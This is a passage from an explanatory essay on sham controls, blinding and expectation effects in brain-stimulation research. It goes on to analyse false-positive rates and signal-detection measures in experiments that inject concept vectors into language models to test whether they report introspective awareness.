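Both numbers matter because a d′ near zero would also result if nearly everyone in both groups had guessed "sham". The study would then be comparing real current with sham in people who expected little from either. Here the sham group seems to have believed in the treatment about as much as the others did, as a control for expectation requires. One weakness is that only two of the five groups, the sham group and one of the four active ones, were double-blind throughout.

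The sham group had practised for four days, like everyone else, and improved at the multitasking task it had trained on. People who noticed they were getting faster could easily have credited the current, which may explain why so many were convinced. Sham stimulation through the scalp can also produce sensations because, unlike intracranial sham, it often includes brief real current.

In Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024), *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, the sham current rose for 30 seconds and fell for 30 seconds at the beginning and again at the end. The sham group reported more discomfort, particularly pinching, than the group that received about 28 minutes of active stimulation. In the sham group, 62% guessed that their stimulation was active, compared with 42% in the active group.

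Hemmerich and colleagues concluded that the blinding had still worked because the groups' guesses did not differ significantly (p = 0.088). With 60 people in each group, a direct comparison of those two percentages gives a p-value of roughly 0.03. A test chosen after seeing the data is weak evidence, but a result so close to the significance threshold doesn't show that the groups had similar beliefs. If belief in the treatment improves performance, the imbalance would have helped the sham group and hidden some of the current's effect.

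Guesses are even harder to interpret in trials of implanted stimulators, where patients have had months to watch their own symptoms. Suppose most patients who improved guess "active" and most who didn't guess "sham". Those who improved may have noticed a tingle, concluded that the device was on and felt better because of that belief. Or they may have felt better first and guessed "active" for that reason. The final questionnaire would look the same in both cases, but failed blinding would have caused the improvement only in the first.

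Researchers could learn more by asking patients which treatment they think they are getting, and why, before a slow treatment has had time to work. An accurate guess in the first week is more likely to come from a sensation or a careless remark than from lasting relief. The reason matters because "I felt a buzz when they switched it on" points to a different problem from "I've started seeing my friends again". BROADEN did not formally assess whether patients felt anything when stimulation began, so it is unclear how many in the active group had such a clue from the first day.

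Blinding is simpler in laboratory experiments where current flows for seconds and nobody expects to be cured. Suthana, Aghajan and colleagues (2018), in *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation*, ask researchers who study memory this way to report whether each patient was aware of the stimulation. It is just as useful to ask patients about this after sham trials.

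## How expectation and suggestion change what people report

Researchers use blinding to give everyone in a trial similar expectations. This stops expectation from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't show what effect expectation has. To find that out, researchers have to keep the current the same and change what people know or believe about it.

### Open and hidden treatment

In an open-hidden design, every patient receives the real treatment, but only some know when it starts or stops. If the treatment works better for those who know, the extra benefit comes from that knowledge. *Overt versus covert treatment for pain, anxiety, and Parkinson's disease* (2004) concludes that treatments are less effective when patients are completely unaware of them.

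The review *Justice for Placebo* gives some examples involving drugs. In one study, 42 patients recovering from chest surgery received identical morphine infusions, and an hour later those who knew about the morphine reported less pain than those who didn't. Among 30 patients with anxiety, a sedative reduced anxiety within two hours only in those who knew they were getting it.

Both results rest on what patients said, and patients who have just heard that a painkiller is coming may feel obliged to report relief. The researchers also stopped the morphine, openly for some patients and secretly for others. By the tenth hour, 14 patients who knew it had been stopped had asked for more, compared with six who didn't know. Few people ask for morphine to please a doctor, so these requests may be better evidence than reports of relief. But patients who believe they are still receiving morphine have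 less reason to ask for it, even if they hurt just as much.

Comparing open with hidden stimulation tests a bigger change in expectation than comparing open with blinded stimulation. A patient in a blinded trial knows that the next pulse may be real, whereas a patient who receives hidden stimulation doesn't expect a pulse.

### The balanced placebo design

The open-hidden design leaves out people who expect a treatment but don't get it. The balanced placebo design includes them by varying what participants are told independently of what they receive. Researchers have mostly used it to study alcohol and caffeine, according to *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, but it works for stimulation too.

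| | Hears "the stimulator is on" | Hears "the stimulator is off" |
|---|---|---|
| Current on | Current and expectation | Current without expectation |
| Current off | Expectation without current | Neither |

The difference between the two cells in the bottom row is the effect of expectation alone. The difference between the two cells in the right-hand column is the effect of current on people who don't expect it. Current and expectation interact if their combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of those two effects.

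If expectation and current interact, an ordinary sham-controlled trial can misestimate the effect of the current alone. Suppose a symptom score improves by 4 points with expectation alone, 5 with current alone and 13 with both. If everyone in the trial believes the stimulator is on, the difference between real and sham stimulation would be 9 points. Researchers would attribute all 9 to the current, which produces only 5 by itself. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* makes the same point about drugs, where subtracting the placebo group's result can overestimate or underestimate the drug's effect.

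If the outcome is a yes-or-no report, researchers can get hit rates from the cells where current was delivered and false-positive rates from the cells where it wasn't. They can then calculate sensitivity (d′) and response criterion (c) separately for each instruction, which shows whether the instruction changed anything besides people's readiness to say yes.

The main drawback is that researchers have to deceive participants in two of the four cells, as *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* describes a common half version, in which researchers give everyone a placebo and tell half of them it is the real drug. This version is easier to run, but it can't show whether expectation changes the effect of a real treatment.

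*The Role of Expectation and Beliefs* (Braga, Barbiani and colleagues, 2021) reviews several experiments that varied both what people were told and whether they received real or sham stimulation through the scalp. In one, Ray and colleagues led people to expect either active or sham stimulation, then measured food craving and eating. Expecting active stimulation reduced both, and expectation alone cut the calories people ate by 37.4% in a single session. The current had no effect, whichever kind of stimulation people expected. People who think they have received an appetite treatment might eat less because they can tell the researchers hope they will, so the result doesn't show that they felt less hungry.

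Rabipour and colleagues gave people information sheets that described scalp stimulation as either very effective or not very effective. On a working memory task, those who read the discouraging sheet did worse if they then received real current, which suggests that expectation and stimulation interact. In a follow-up with different tasks and a different brain target, the sheets again changed what people expected, but neither the sheets nor the current changed their performance.

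### Knowing that the stimulator is on

The subthalamic nucleus is a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. Deep brain stimulation there is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, so researchers can use it to test what expectation adds to effective stimulation.

In *Expectation and the Placebo Effect in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, Mercado, Constantoyannis and colleagues (2006) tested ten patients who had gone 12 hours without medication or stimulation. Each patient went through four conditions in random order, with the stimulator on or off and the patient knowing or not knowing which. After 15 minutes in each condition, an examiner who didn't know the setting scored the patient's movement on a standard scale, where higher scores are worse.

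| | Patient knew | Patient didn't know | Effect of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulator on | 30.6 | 34.5 | 3.9 points better |
| Stimulator off | 50.7 | 47.6 | 3.1 points worse |
| Benefit of stimulation | 20.1 | 13.1 | 7.0 points more |

Mercado and colleagues treat the 7 points as the placebo effect, or about 35% of the benefit that patients got when they knew the setting. This overstates what expectation adds to the treatment in everyday use, because almost half of the 7 points comes from a nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of a placebo effect: patients did worse when they knew the stimulator was off. Knowing that the stimulator was on improved scores by 3.9 points, which is the relevant figure for someone whose stimulator runs all day.

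The estimate is also very imprecise. The p-value for the 7-point difference was 0.049, which implies a 95% interval from just above 0 to about 14 points.

Some patients notice almost immediately when their stimulator comes on. The researchers therefore switched it on briefly before each condition and then pressed "on" or "off" at random. This hid the moment of switching, but patients could still notice if their tremor stopped a minute later. If they worked out the setting from their symptoms, they weren't fully blinded, and the study would have underestimated the effect of knowing whether the stimulator was on.

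*Expectation modulates the response to subthalamic nucleus stimulation in Parkinsonian patients* (Pollo, Lopiano and colleagues, 2002) reports an earlier experiment that measured how fast seven patients moved their right hand. According to *Role of expectations in clinical outcomes after deep brain stimulation* (Mameli, Zirone and colleagues, 2023), the researchers cut the current to 20% of its usual level, raised it to 40% and then restored it. In one session, they truthfully warned patients that their movement would get worse and then improve. In another, they said that the first change would make no difference and that the second would bring a big improvement. Patients moved faster after the false assurances, both at 20% of the usual current (p = 0.027) and at 40% (p = 0.045).

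The current was the same in both sessions, so the difference presumably came from what the researchers said. But without a neutral session, it isn't clear whether the reassurance made patients faster or the warning made them slower.

Researchers in Düsseldorf tried to settle this by adding a control condition. In their first experiment, which Mameli and colleagues also summarise, 24 patients heard that the stimulation would greatly improve their movement, greatly impair it or have no effect on it. Off medication, patients moved their arms faster after the positive suggestion than after the negative one (p = 0.005). Neither result differed significantly from the control condition, and finger movements didn't change.

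The group then studied 24 patients whose main symptom was tremor. In *Expectation Modulates the Effect of Deep Brain Stimulation* (2013), Keitel, Ferrea and colleagues gave them three similar suggestions and switched on the same therapeutic stimulation each time. The suggestions had no significant effect on tremor or speed of movement across the patients as a whole.

The title of that paper is based on results from a subgroup. Of the 20 patients on medication whose tremor data were analysed, eight had at least 10% less tremor after the positive suggestion than in the control condition, and five had at least 10% more after the negative one. But each tremor measurement came from 30 seconds of rest. If tremor varies by more than 10% between recordings, some patients will cross that threshold regardless of the suggestion. It would help to know how many patients changed by at least 10% in the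 opposite direction to the suggestion.

Keitel and colleagues also report that the five patients whose tremor worsened produced fewer words on one of four verbal tests (p < 0.05). They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, whose smallest possible exact two-sided p-value with five patients is 0.0625. The reported value must therefore come from an approximation or a one-sided test, so it is very weak evidence.

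The control condition wasn't neutral either. These patients had lived with a stimulator that helped them, and the doctor told them that the next stimulation would do nothing. That is closer to telling them "the stimulator is off", as in the balanced placebo design, than to telling them nothing. An improvement over the control condition could therefore have come from not hearing this discouraging message.

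### Effort or physiology?

These experiments help show whether expectation changes anything besides what patients report, although none of them asked patients whether they felt the current. Compliance can affect movement too, because a patient who believes the stimulator is on may simply try harder.

The results fit this explanation fairly well. People can move a hand faster by trying, but resting tremor is much harder to suppress at will. Expectation changed the speed of movement in two experiments but didn't change average tremor. Mercado and colleagues prefer an explanation based on dopamine, the chemical messenger that patients with Parkinson's disease lack. They argue that slowness is the symptom most closely related to the loss of dopamine, and knowledge affected slowness most clearly in their study. But the p-value was 0.059 for slowness, 0.10 for stiffness and 0.23 for tremor, so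 their data are weak evidence that the symptoms responded differently.

Other experiments give better evidence for a physiological effect. Keitel and colleagues cite experiments in which patients released dopamine in the brain after taking a dummy drug they believed was a powerful treatment. The firing of neurons in the subthalamic nucleus also changed as stiffness improved. Effort and dopamine could both contribute, and a patient who feels more capable may well try harder.

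Heart rate is harder to change on purpose. Benedetti, Lanotte and Lopiano (2004), in *Autonomic and emotional responses to open and hidden stimulations*, stimulated sites throughout the subthalamic region while recording patients' heart rates. At the upper sites, the response was the same whether or not patients knew they were being stimulated. At the lower sites, which are more involved in emotion, heart rate and emotional responses depended on whether patients knew.

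Lanotte, Lopiano and colleagues (2005), in *Expectation enhances autonomic responses to stimulation of the human subthalamic limbic region*, compared responses to different strengths of stimulation. At the lower sites, it took a stronger stimulus to change heart rate when the stimulation was hidden from the person receiving it. Hiding it made no difference at the upper sites.

The contrast between sites makes the result convincing. If patients' hearts had reacted only to the news that stimulation was starting, they should have reacted at the upper sites too. Expectation seems instead to have changed how the body responded to current in one area.

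If the same thing happens to feelings during a mapping session, sham trials can't correct for it. A patient who expects a pulse might feel a faint emotion that the same current would not produce unannounced, yet feel nothing on a sham trial. The false-positive rate would then be zero even though expectation had shaped the report. To detect this effect, clinicians would need to use hidden pulses as well as sham ones. This is conjecture, because the experiments measured heart rate and emotional responses in patients with Parkinson's disease, not detection in patients with epilepsy.

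### Feeling a current that never flowed

In the Parkinson's experiments, expectation altered the effect of real current. It can also lead people to report current when there is none.

In *Effects of online and offline trigeminal nerve stimulation on visuomotor learning*, Arias and Buneo (2024) tested whether stimulating a nerve that serves the face, through electrodes on the forehead, helped healthy young adults learn a reaching task in virtual reality. In each of two experiments, 21 participants received sham stimulation without any current, even the brief burst that scalp studies often use as a sham.

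The researchers made the sham persuasive. They told participants that they would choose a comfortable level of stimulation and that participants "may or may not feel" it. They pretended to raise the current to a tolerable level while the stimulator made its usual sounds. After about 20 minutes, participants said whether they had felt the stimulation and marked where on a drawing of a face.

Five of the 21 sham participants in the first experiment said they had felt it, as did eight of the 21 in the second. Together that is 31% (95% interval 19% to 46%). In the second experiment, more people reported discomfort in the sham group (seven) than in either of the groups that received current (five and two).

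The sham participants who reported feeling the current seemed to do better than those who didn't, but only later in the task in the first experiment and only early in the second. In the second experiment, participants gave these reports after 200 trials of learning, so those who were doing well could have concluded that something was helping them. This can't explain the first experiment, where participants gave their reports before the learning began. But only five people in that experiment reported feeling anything, and Arias and Buneo considered the subgroups too small for a statistical test.

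Sham stimulation through the scalp can also change how much control people report having over their actions. In an experiment that Braga and colleagues describe, researchers told participants to expect stimulation to impair their thinking, then gave them sham stimulation. Participants reported a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions, than in a control condition. Scalp recordings also showed an increase in a brain rhythm that may reflect extra mental control.

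The recordings make it less likely that participants were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear, but they don't show that participants' sense of agency had changed. Someone who expects to make mistakes will probably monitor their performance more closely, and that alone might alter the brain rhythm.

Patients with electrodes in their brains can report improvement even when no current is delivered. *The effects of deep-brain non-stimulation in severe obsessive-compulsive disorder* pools individual patients' results from randomised trials and finds that symptom scores fell by about 5 points, or 14.9%, between the start of the trial and the end of sham stimulation. This drop would also reflect the surgery and any natural improvement, so not all of it is due to expectation.

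### What a false report gets wrong

Arias and Buneo's 13 participants were wrong to say that they had felt the stimulation, but they may still have felt something. They could have given the same answer for several reasons, only some of which involve a mistake about their own sensations.

Some participants may have felt nothing and said yes to be helpful, so the suggestion changed only their answer. Others may have mistaken a real itch under the electrode for current, so the suggestion changed how they interpreted an ordinary sensation. The suggestion may also have changed the experience itself by producing a tingle that would not otherwise have occurred.

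A balanced placebo design would help distinguish these explanations because it includes a group that wears the electrodes knowing that the stimulator is off. Arias and Buneo had no such group. If a third of the people in it also marked a tingle on the drawing when asked about any sensations, the suggestion need not have created the tingles. Researchers could also ask participants what they felt before asking what they thought had caused it. "Did you feel the stimulation?" combines the two questions, so someone who wrongly attributed a real itch to the stimulator would give the same answer as someone who made up the sensation.

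The nerve study can't settle the matter, but misinterpretation needs the fewest assumptions, since the electrodes provided plenty to misinterpret.

Pain experiments come closer to showing a change in experience. Braga and colleagues describe work by Aslaksen and colleagues in which people who received sham stimulation rated pain as less intense than people without electrodes on their scalps, though politeness could explain the difference. Krummenacher and colleagues led participants to believe that magnetic stimulation would relieve pain. Participants tolerated more heat with sham stimulation, but real stimulation of part of the frontal cortex suppressed this effect. Politeness is a less natural explanation for this result.

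The experiment suggests that participants' pain really changed, but doesn't prove it. If they had only been reporting less pain than they felt, it isn't obvious why a magnetic pulse would stop them. But the region the pulse disrupts may also help people follow instructions or keep up an effort, in which case disrupting it would reduce compliance too.

The heart-rate results are hard to attribute to compliance, but heart rate can change without any change in what a person feels. The evidence would be strongest if a suggestion changed both what people report and a bodily response they can't easily control, and if the two changes rose and fell together.

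The claim about the current is false in every case, but the person's description of the feeling may be true, so calling the reports "simply false" goes too far. Whether the description is true depends on how the report arose, which researchers can't determine from a yes-or-no answer.

### Why false reports look rarer in brain mapping

Fox and Parvizi's patients gave false reports on 6.9% of sham trials, compared with 31% in the nerve study. Much of the gap arises because the researchers counted different things.

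| | Brain mapping (Fox and Parvizi) | Nerve stimulation (Arias and Buneo) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Did you notice anything?" | Did you feel the stimulation, and where? |
| Time it covers | Seconds | About 20 minutes |
| Earlier experience of real current | Usually, in the same session | None in the experiment |
| False reports per question | 11 of 159 (6.9%) | 13 of 42 (31%) |
| People with a false report | 11 of 44 (25%) | 13 of 42 (31%) |

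The two rates are close when counted by person. The mapping patients had more chances to answer wrongly, with an average of 3.6 questions each, but each question covered only a few seconds. The nerve participants had 20 minutes to notice something, during which people in the active groups received current in about 20 half-minute bursts. If each sham participant had a slightly under 2% chance of feeling something in each of the corresponding periods, independently of the others, about 31% of them would feel something at least once.

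The comparison by person is somewhat uncertain, because only seven of 67 patients gave a false report in the other Stanford count, by Fox and colleagues. Those patients had fewer sham trials each, though. The two settings may still really differ, and several features could explain why.

The wording of the questions is an obvious possible explanation. The clinician's open question lets a patient say "no" without contradicting anyone. Arias and Buneo's question presupposed that there was a stimulation to feel, and the drawing encouraged participants to locate it. They also warned participants that they might not feel anything, which should have made it easier to say "no" but also told them to look for something faint. Telling a language model in the prompt that thoughts may be injected raises the same concern.

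The delay before people report probably matters too. A mapping patient reports on the last few seconds, while a participant who looks back over 20 minutes has to decide whether a half-remembered itch counts. Braga and colleagues mention an experiment in which Greinacher and colleagues asked people every 30 seconds whether current was flowing through their scalp. The participants noticed when the brief sham current stopped. A drawback of asking so often is that it directs people's attention to their skin.

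The strength of the real effect may also help mapping patients. According to Braga and colleagues, expectations bias perception most when the sensory input is weak, noisy or ambiguous. A patient who has just felt a hand jerk or seen a flash of light has a clear sensation to compare with the absence of one. The tremor experiment fits this idea, since stimulation usually suppresses tremor within a minute and patients could see it was working, whatever the doctor had told them.

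Experiencing a real effect can also make people more likely to report false ones, as may have happened with the two patients of Fox and Parvizi who reported smells on sham trials. In studies of chronic pain, sham magnetic stimulation relieved pain more when it followed a successful real session than when it followed an unsuccessful one. Past experience might therefore make patients less likely to imagine effects in general but more likely to imagine the one they have just had.

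Ambiguity is probably the hardest factor to separate from the others, because electrodes on the forehead constantly cause real sensations, while nothing new touches a brain-mapping patient when a sham trial begins.

These explanations are conjecture, because the two studies differed in all of these ways at once and involved different kinds of people. Clinicians could test the effect of wording within an ordinary mapping session. After a random half of the sham trials, they would ask "Did you notice anything?", and after the other half, "Where did you feel the current?" The same patients would answer both questions within seconds, with the same electrodes and the same experience of real pulses.

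## No-injection trials and false-positive rates in language models

A patient on a sham trial still has electrodes in place and remembers earlier pulses, so a false report may come from a lingering smell or a real itch. A no-injection trial on a language model leaves out only the concept vector and removes most of these explanations. If the model still claims to detect an injected thought, the claim must come from the prompt, the model's training or random word selection.

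### How a no-injection trial runs

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic uses the same prompt for injection and control trials. He tells the model that he will inject a thought on 50% of trials and that the other half are controls. He writes the model's first reply, "Ok", himself, then announces "Trial 1" and asks his usual question.

Each trial is a new conversation, labelled "Trial 1", that ends with the model's answer. The model has no memory of earlier trials, so it can't learn from them what an injection is like or that the stated odds are wrong, and an injection in one trial can't affect the next. Lindsey ran 50 injection trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and apparently 100 no-injection trials for each model.

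Stating the odds makes "no" an acceptable answer, but it also implies that a "yes" has an even chance of being right. Because the same sentence appears on every trial, it can't by itself explain why "yes" answers are more common when something has been injected.

At the setting Lindsey used, the model picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. One hundred no-injection trials are 100 samples of the model's possible answers to a single prompt, whereas sham trials in a hospital vary in patient, stimulation site and preceding pulse.

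### What the judge knows

Lindsey's judge, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the question and the answer but no information about the activations. It uses separate prompts to grade whether the answer is coherent, whether it claims an unusual or injected thought, and whether it makes that claim and then names the right concept. Only the naming prompt includes the injected word.

These criteria make a hit harder to score than a false positive. A hit requires a coherent answer that names the right concept, but any claim of an injected thought on a no-injection trial counts as a false positive. A model that detected every injection but always named the wrong concept would have a hit rate of zero. The stricter standard for hits makes a positive result more convincing and a negative result less convincing.

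By contrast, one of the judge's instructions is lenient, accepting "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the injected word as an answer. A model could write that without having detected anything unusual, because the vector made it more likely to discuss the word. This leniency can raise the hit rate, but it has no direct equivalent on no-injection trials, where there is no injected word to name.

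The judge's mistakes can be written into the rates. Suppose a model claims an injection on a share r of trials. The judge overlooks a share m of these claims and wrongly finds a claim in a share e of the denials. The recorded rate is then

r(1 − m) + (1 − r)e

If the judge records no claims in 100 no-injection trials, it must rarely record a claim that the model didn't make, so the result is a check on the judge as well as on the model. It is weaker evidence about how often the judge misses claims that the model did make. A judge that missed half of them would double the highest true rate of claims compatible with the result. Missing that many seems unlikely when the answers are as easy to grade as "Yes, it's about apples".

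Answers from injection trials are harder to grade. After Lindsey injected "ocean" into one model, it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Answers like this hardly ever occur without an injection, so a judge can grade no-injection trials almost perfectly and still make many mistakes on injection trials. People could check for this by grading a random sample of both kinds of answer without knowing which ones followed an injection.

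Two later studies used different judges and different rules. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues worked mainly with Google's Gemma3-27B.

| Study | Judge | Knows the injected word when grading the claim | Incoherent answers |
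|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | Count as misses |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | Left out |
| Macar and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | No | Count as "no" |

A judge that is given the injected word can be biased in the same way as an unblinded rater. Lederman and Mahowald also instructed their judge to be very lenient about whether an answer named the word, and they acknowledge that it was sometimes too permissive. For one experiment, they instead searched the answers for the exact word.

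How a study counts incoherent answers can matter even more. Strong injections often garble a model's output. Suppose that 60 of 100 injected answers are garbled and 20 of the other 40 claim an injection. The hit rate is 20% if garbled answers count as "no" and 50% if they are left out. Without an injection, garbled answers should be rare, so the false-positive rate is about the same under either rule. Hit rates from studies that use different rules therefore can't be compared directly, even if neither study found any false positives.

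Researchers can score the yes-or-no part without a judge. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tells the model to start with "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no" and supplies the first three words, so the model's next word is its answer. The drawback is that the model must answer immediately and can't write "I'm not sure" first.

### Rates for the Claude models

Lindsey tested nine models that Anthropic had released, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. None produced a false positive in 100 trials. Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at its best layer and strength. Opus 4 did about as well, and the others did worse.

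Lindsey ran 50 trials at each combination of layer and injection strength, so Opus 4.1's 20% success rate represents about 10 successes, with a 95% interval from 11% to 33%. The rate could also be too high because Lindsey chose the best of many combinations. If 20 combinations all had a true success rate of 10%, the highest observed rate would typically be about 18%. But selection probably explains little of the result, because Opus 4.1 succeeded on 18% of another 50 trials when Lindsey repeated the test with a slightly different prompt. Selection doesn't affect the false-positive rate, because trials without an injection have no layer or strength to choose.

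If injection and no-injection trials had the same rate of claimed detections, chance would put all ten claims in the 50 injection trials and none in the 100 no-injection trials only about once in 100,000 experiments. With the usual correction for a zero count, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials, d′ is about 1.8 and the criterion about +1.7. By this measure Opus 4.1 is extremely conservative, since it misses most injections but seems almost never to report one that didn't happen.

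A model that says yes on an injection trial, for whatever reason, will often name the right word too, because the injected vector also pushes it towards that word. Requiring the right word therefore doesn't exclude lucky guesses. When Macar and colleagues wrote the beginning of the answer themselves, so that Gemma had already claimed an injection, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time in one sample of 100 concepts. No-injection trials can't show whether the injection itself biases the model towards saying yes.

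Lindsey also tested unreleased variants trained to avoid refusals, which he calls "helpful-only". They share base models with the production versions, but their training put less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some had a high false-positive rate. The helpful-only Opus 4 most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant", and sometimes an umbrella, a carousel, a vacation or the colour blue.

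The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 succeeded on injection trials significantly more often than they gave false positives, which suggests that they can detect some injected concepts. They may be less cautious about reporting a concept, rather than less able to detect one.

Base models have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The ones Lindsey tested generally gave many false positives, and none had a rate of correct answers above its false-positive rate. That result alone doesn't show that base models can't detect injections, because a false positive only requires claiming an injection, while a correct answer also requires naming the injected word. A base model that claimed an injection on 60% of injected trials and 30% of empty ones would be detecting something. But if it named the right word in only a third of its claims on injected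 trials, it would score 20% minus 30%, or −10 points.

All these rates are for Claude models released before Sonnet 4.5. Training can change the false-positive rate so much that these figures are a poor guide to later models.

### What a count of zero can hide

If a model's true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

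p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is close to 3/n. If the true false-positive rate were above it, n trials would produce at least one false positive more than 95% of the time.

| Model | False positives | Highest plausible rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Production Claude models, each | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 of 30 | 9.5% |

The three findings of zero false reports are not equally informative, because they come from different numbers of trials. Fox and Parvizi's patients gave false reports on 6.9% of sham trials. A model with that rate would have a 12% chance of giving no false reports in 30 trials, 3% in 50 and less than 0.1% in 100. Opus 4.1 almost certainly gives false reports less often than those patients did, at least with this prompt, but Qwen might not.

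Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen, about 2,000 for every no-injection trial, and 26,272 on Llama. The imbalance makes little difference where the hit rate is high. When they injected concepts at layer 30, 53.9% of Qwen's coherent answers and 31.7% of Llama's contained a claim of injection, well above either bound.

The uncertainty in the false-positive rate matters more at the layers where the models did worst. Qwen's detection rate was 3.6% at layer 80, and Llama's was 4.3% at layer 70. Both are below the upper bounds on the false-positive rates, so these models could have made as many claims with nothing injected. Lederman and Mahowald found that the detection rates were above zero, but it is more useful to compare them with the false-positive rates. A few thousand more no-injection trials would have settled whether the detection rates were higher, and would have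 added only a few per cent to the total number of trials.

The way words are sampled can also turn a small chance of a false positive into a measured rate of zero. Lederman and Mahowald let the models choose only from the most likely words that together made up 80% of the probability. If a model gave "No" an 85% chance of opening its answer and "Yes" a 15% chance, it would open with "No" every time. The same restriction applied on injection trials, so the comparison is fair, but the zero rate shows only that the models strongly favoured "No", and "Yes" may still have had some probability. As far as the published procedure shows, Lindsey used no such cut-off.

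Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can read off the probability that its first word is "Yes", even if it is one in a thousand, without having to count answers. Macar and colleagues used a version of this method to save computing time in one analysis, weighting each possible first word by how often answers that began with it went on to claim an injection. The weighting is necessary because the first word doesn't always settle the answer. One response from Opus 4.1 started by denying that it detected anything, then mentioned amphitheaters, described this as odd and changed the answer to yes.

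*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a more recent experiment with far more control trials, using models that process pictures as well as text. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 3 of 972 no-injection trials (0.3%, 95% interval 0.1% to 0.9%). This is consistent with the 0% that Macar and colleagues report for the same model on a different, text-only task. Qwen3-VL-8B gave no false positives.

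### How training sets the rate

Macar and colleagues tested Gemma's base version and its instruct version, which Google trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Unlike Lindsey, they counted any coherent claim of an injection, both in trials with an injection and in trials without one.

| Version of Gemma3-27B | Claims with an injection | Claims without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base, low to moderate strengths | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
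| Instruct, moderate strength | 38.2% | 0% |

The base model claimed an injection about as often without one as with one, so its d′ is close to zero, while the instruct model's claims nearly always followed a real injection. Judged by the middle column alone, the two versions would seem equally good at detecting injections, and the base model would seem twice as good as Opus 4.1, which has 20% in that column.

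The base model said "yes" slightly less often with an injection than without. The judge counted garbled answers as "no", so injections may have lowered the rate just by garbling some answers. For example, if a model would say "yes" 42% of the time with or without an injection, but the injection garbles 5% of its answers, the measured rate falls to about 40%.

A base model may claim an injection so readily because it continues the text in front of it. After a researcher announces that he can put thoughts into a machine, a story in which the machine feels something is at least as natural as one in which it doesn't. This is conjecture, but it would explain a false-positive rate not far from the 50% stated in the prompt.

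To find out when in training this changes, Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published copies from several stages. OLMo first learned to predict text, then went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The last stage was reinforcement learning.

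The base model and the supervised fine-tuned model both gave many false positives. DPO was the first training stage to bring the false-positive rate down to about zero while the model still reported a moderate share of real injections.

The researchers then ran their own short training experiments, starting from the supervised model and using 5,000 pairs of answers.

| OLMo-3.1-32B after | Claims with an injection minus claims without | Injections claimed and correctly named |
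|---|---|---|
| Official supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 points | 1.7% |
| Official DPO | +9.8 points | 3.5% |
| Experimental DPO | +14.4 points | 7.0% |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 points | 4.6% |
| DPO with half the pairs swapped at random | +0.6 points | 3.6% |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 points | 1.0% |

OLMo's ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart seems to depend on the comparison between better and worse answers. Imitating the better answers alone didn't help, and neither did DPO with scrambled preferences. The subject of the answers mattered much less. The model could still tell the trials apart when the researchers removed any one category of examples, such as safety or mathematics. So OLMo probably didn't learn to say "no" from particular examples about AI systems and their inner lives.

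On trials with no injection, the model that only imitated preferred answers claimed injections more often than the official DPO model did, although it would look better at introspection judging by the right-hand column alone.

DPO doesn't always produce this result. At one value of the setting that controls how far the model may drift from its starting point, OLMo's advantage on injected trials disappeared. On the base version of Gemma, the best DPO run gave an advantage of only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's instruct version. Google's training must include something else that helps. Macar and colleagues did not identify how training causes the change.

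Part of the difference between Gemma's base and instruct versions has been identified. In the instruct version, certain patterns in the later layers push the model towards "No". The most important one also responds to ordinary text just before an emphatic no, as in "I can't say no". It is most active when nothing has been injected, and an injection weakens it. In the base version, an injection weakens it much less.

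A learned default of "no" explains why false positives become rare, but a model that always answered "no" would also have no false positives. The instruct version of Gemma differs from such a model because an injection can overcome its default.

### More sensitive or less cautious?

Training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests may also teach it to deny having inner states. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing the "refusal direction", a pattern of activations that differs between harmful and harmless requests. With a fairly weak injection, removing the direction raised Gemma's hit rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that refusal training had suppressed true detection.

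In signal detection terms, the large improvement could reflect greater sensitivity (d′) or only a greater tendency to answer yes. After the refusal direction was removed, d′ was about 1.8. The earlier d′ depends on how close to zero the false-positive rate really was. If the true rate was 1%, d′ was about 1.1, and Gemma became much more sensitive. If it was about 0.12%, or one in 850, d′ was already 1.8, and removing the refusal direction only made Gemma more inclined to answer yes.

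This calculation assumes two bell curves of equal width, which may not describe a language model well. Still, a count of zero false positives can separate the two interpretations only if it comes from thousands of trials. Macar and colleagues' main measure, the hit rate minus the false-positive rate, can't separate them, because it changes with the criterion even when d′ stays the same.

Either interpretation would support the view that Gemma's usual answers understate what it can detect. They differ on whether removing the refusal direction gave the model better information or only let it report weaker evidence.

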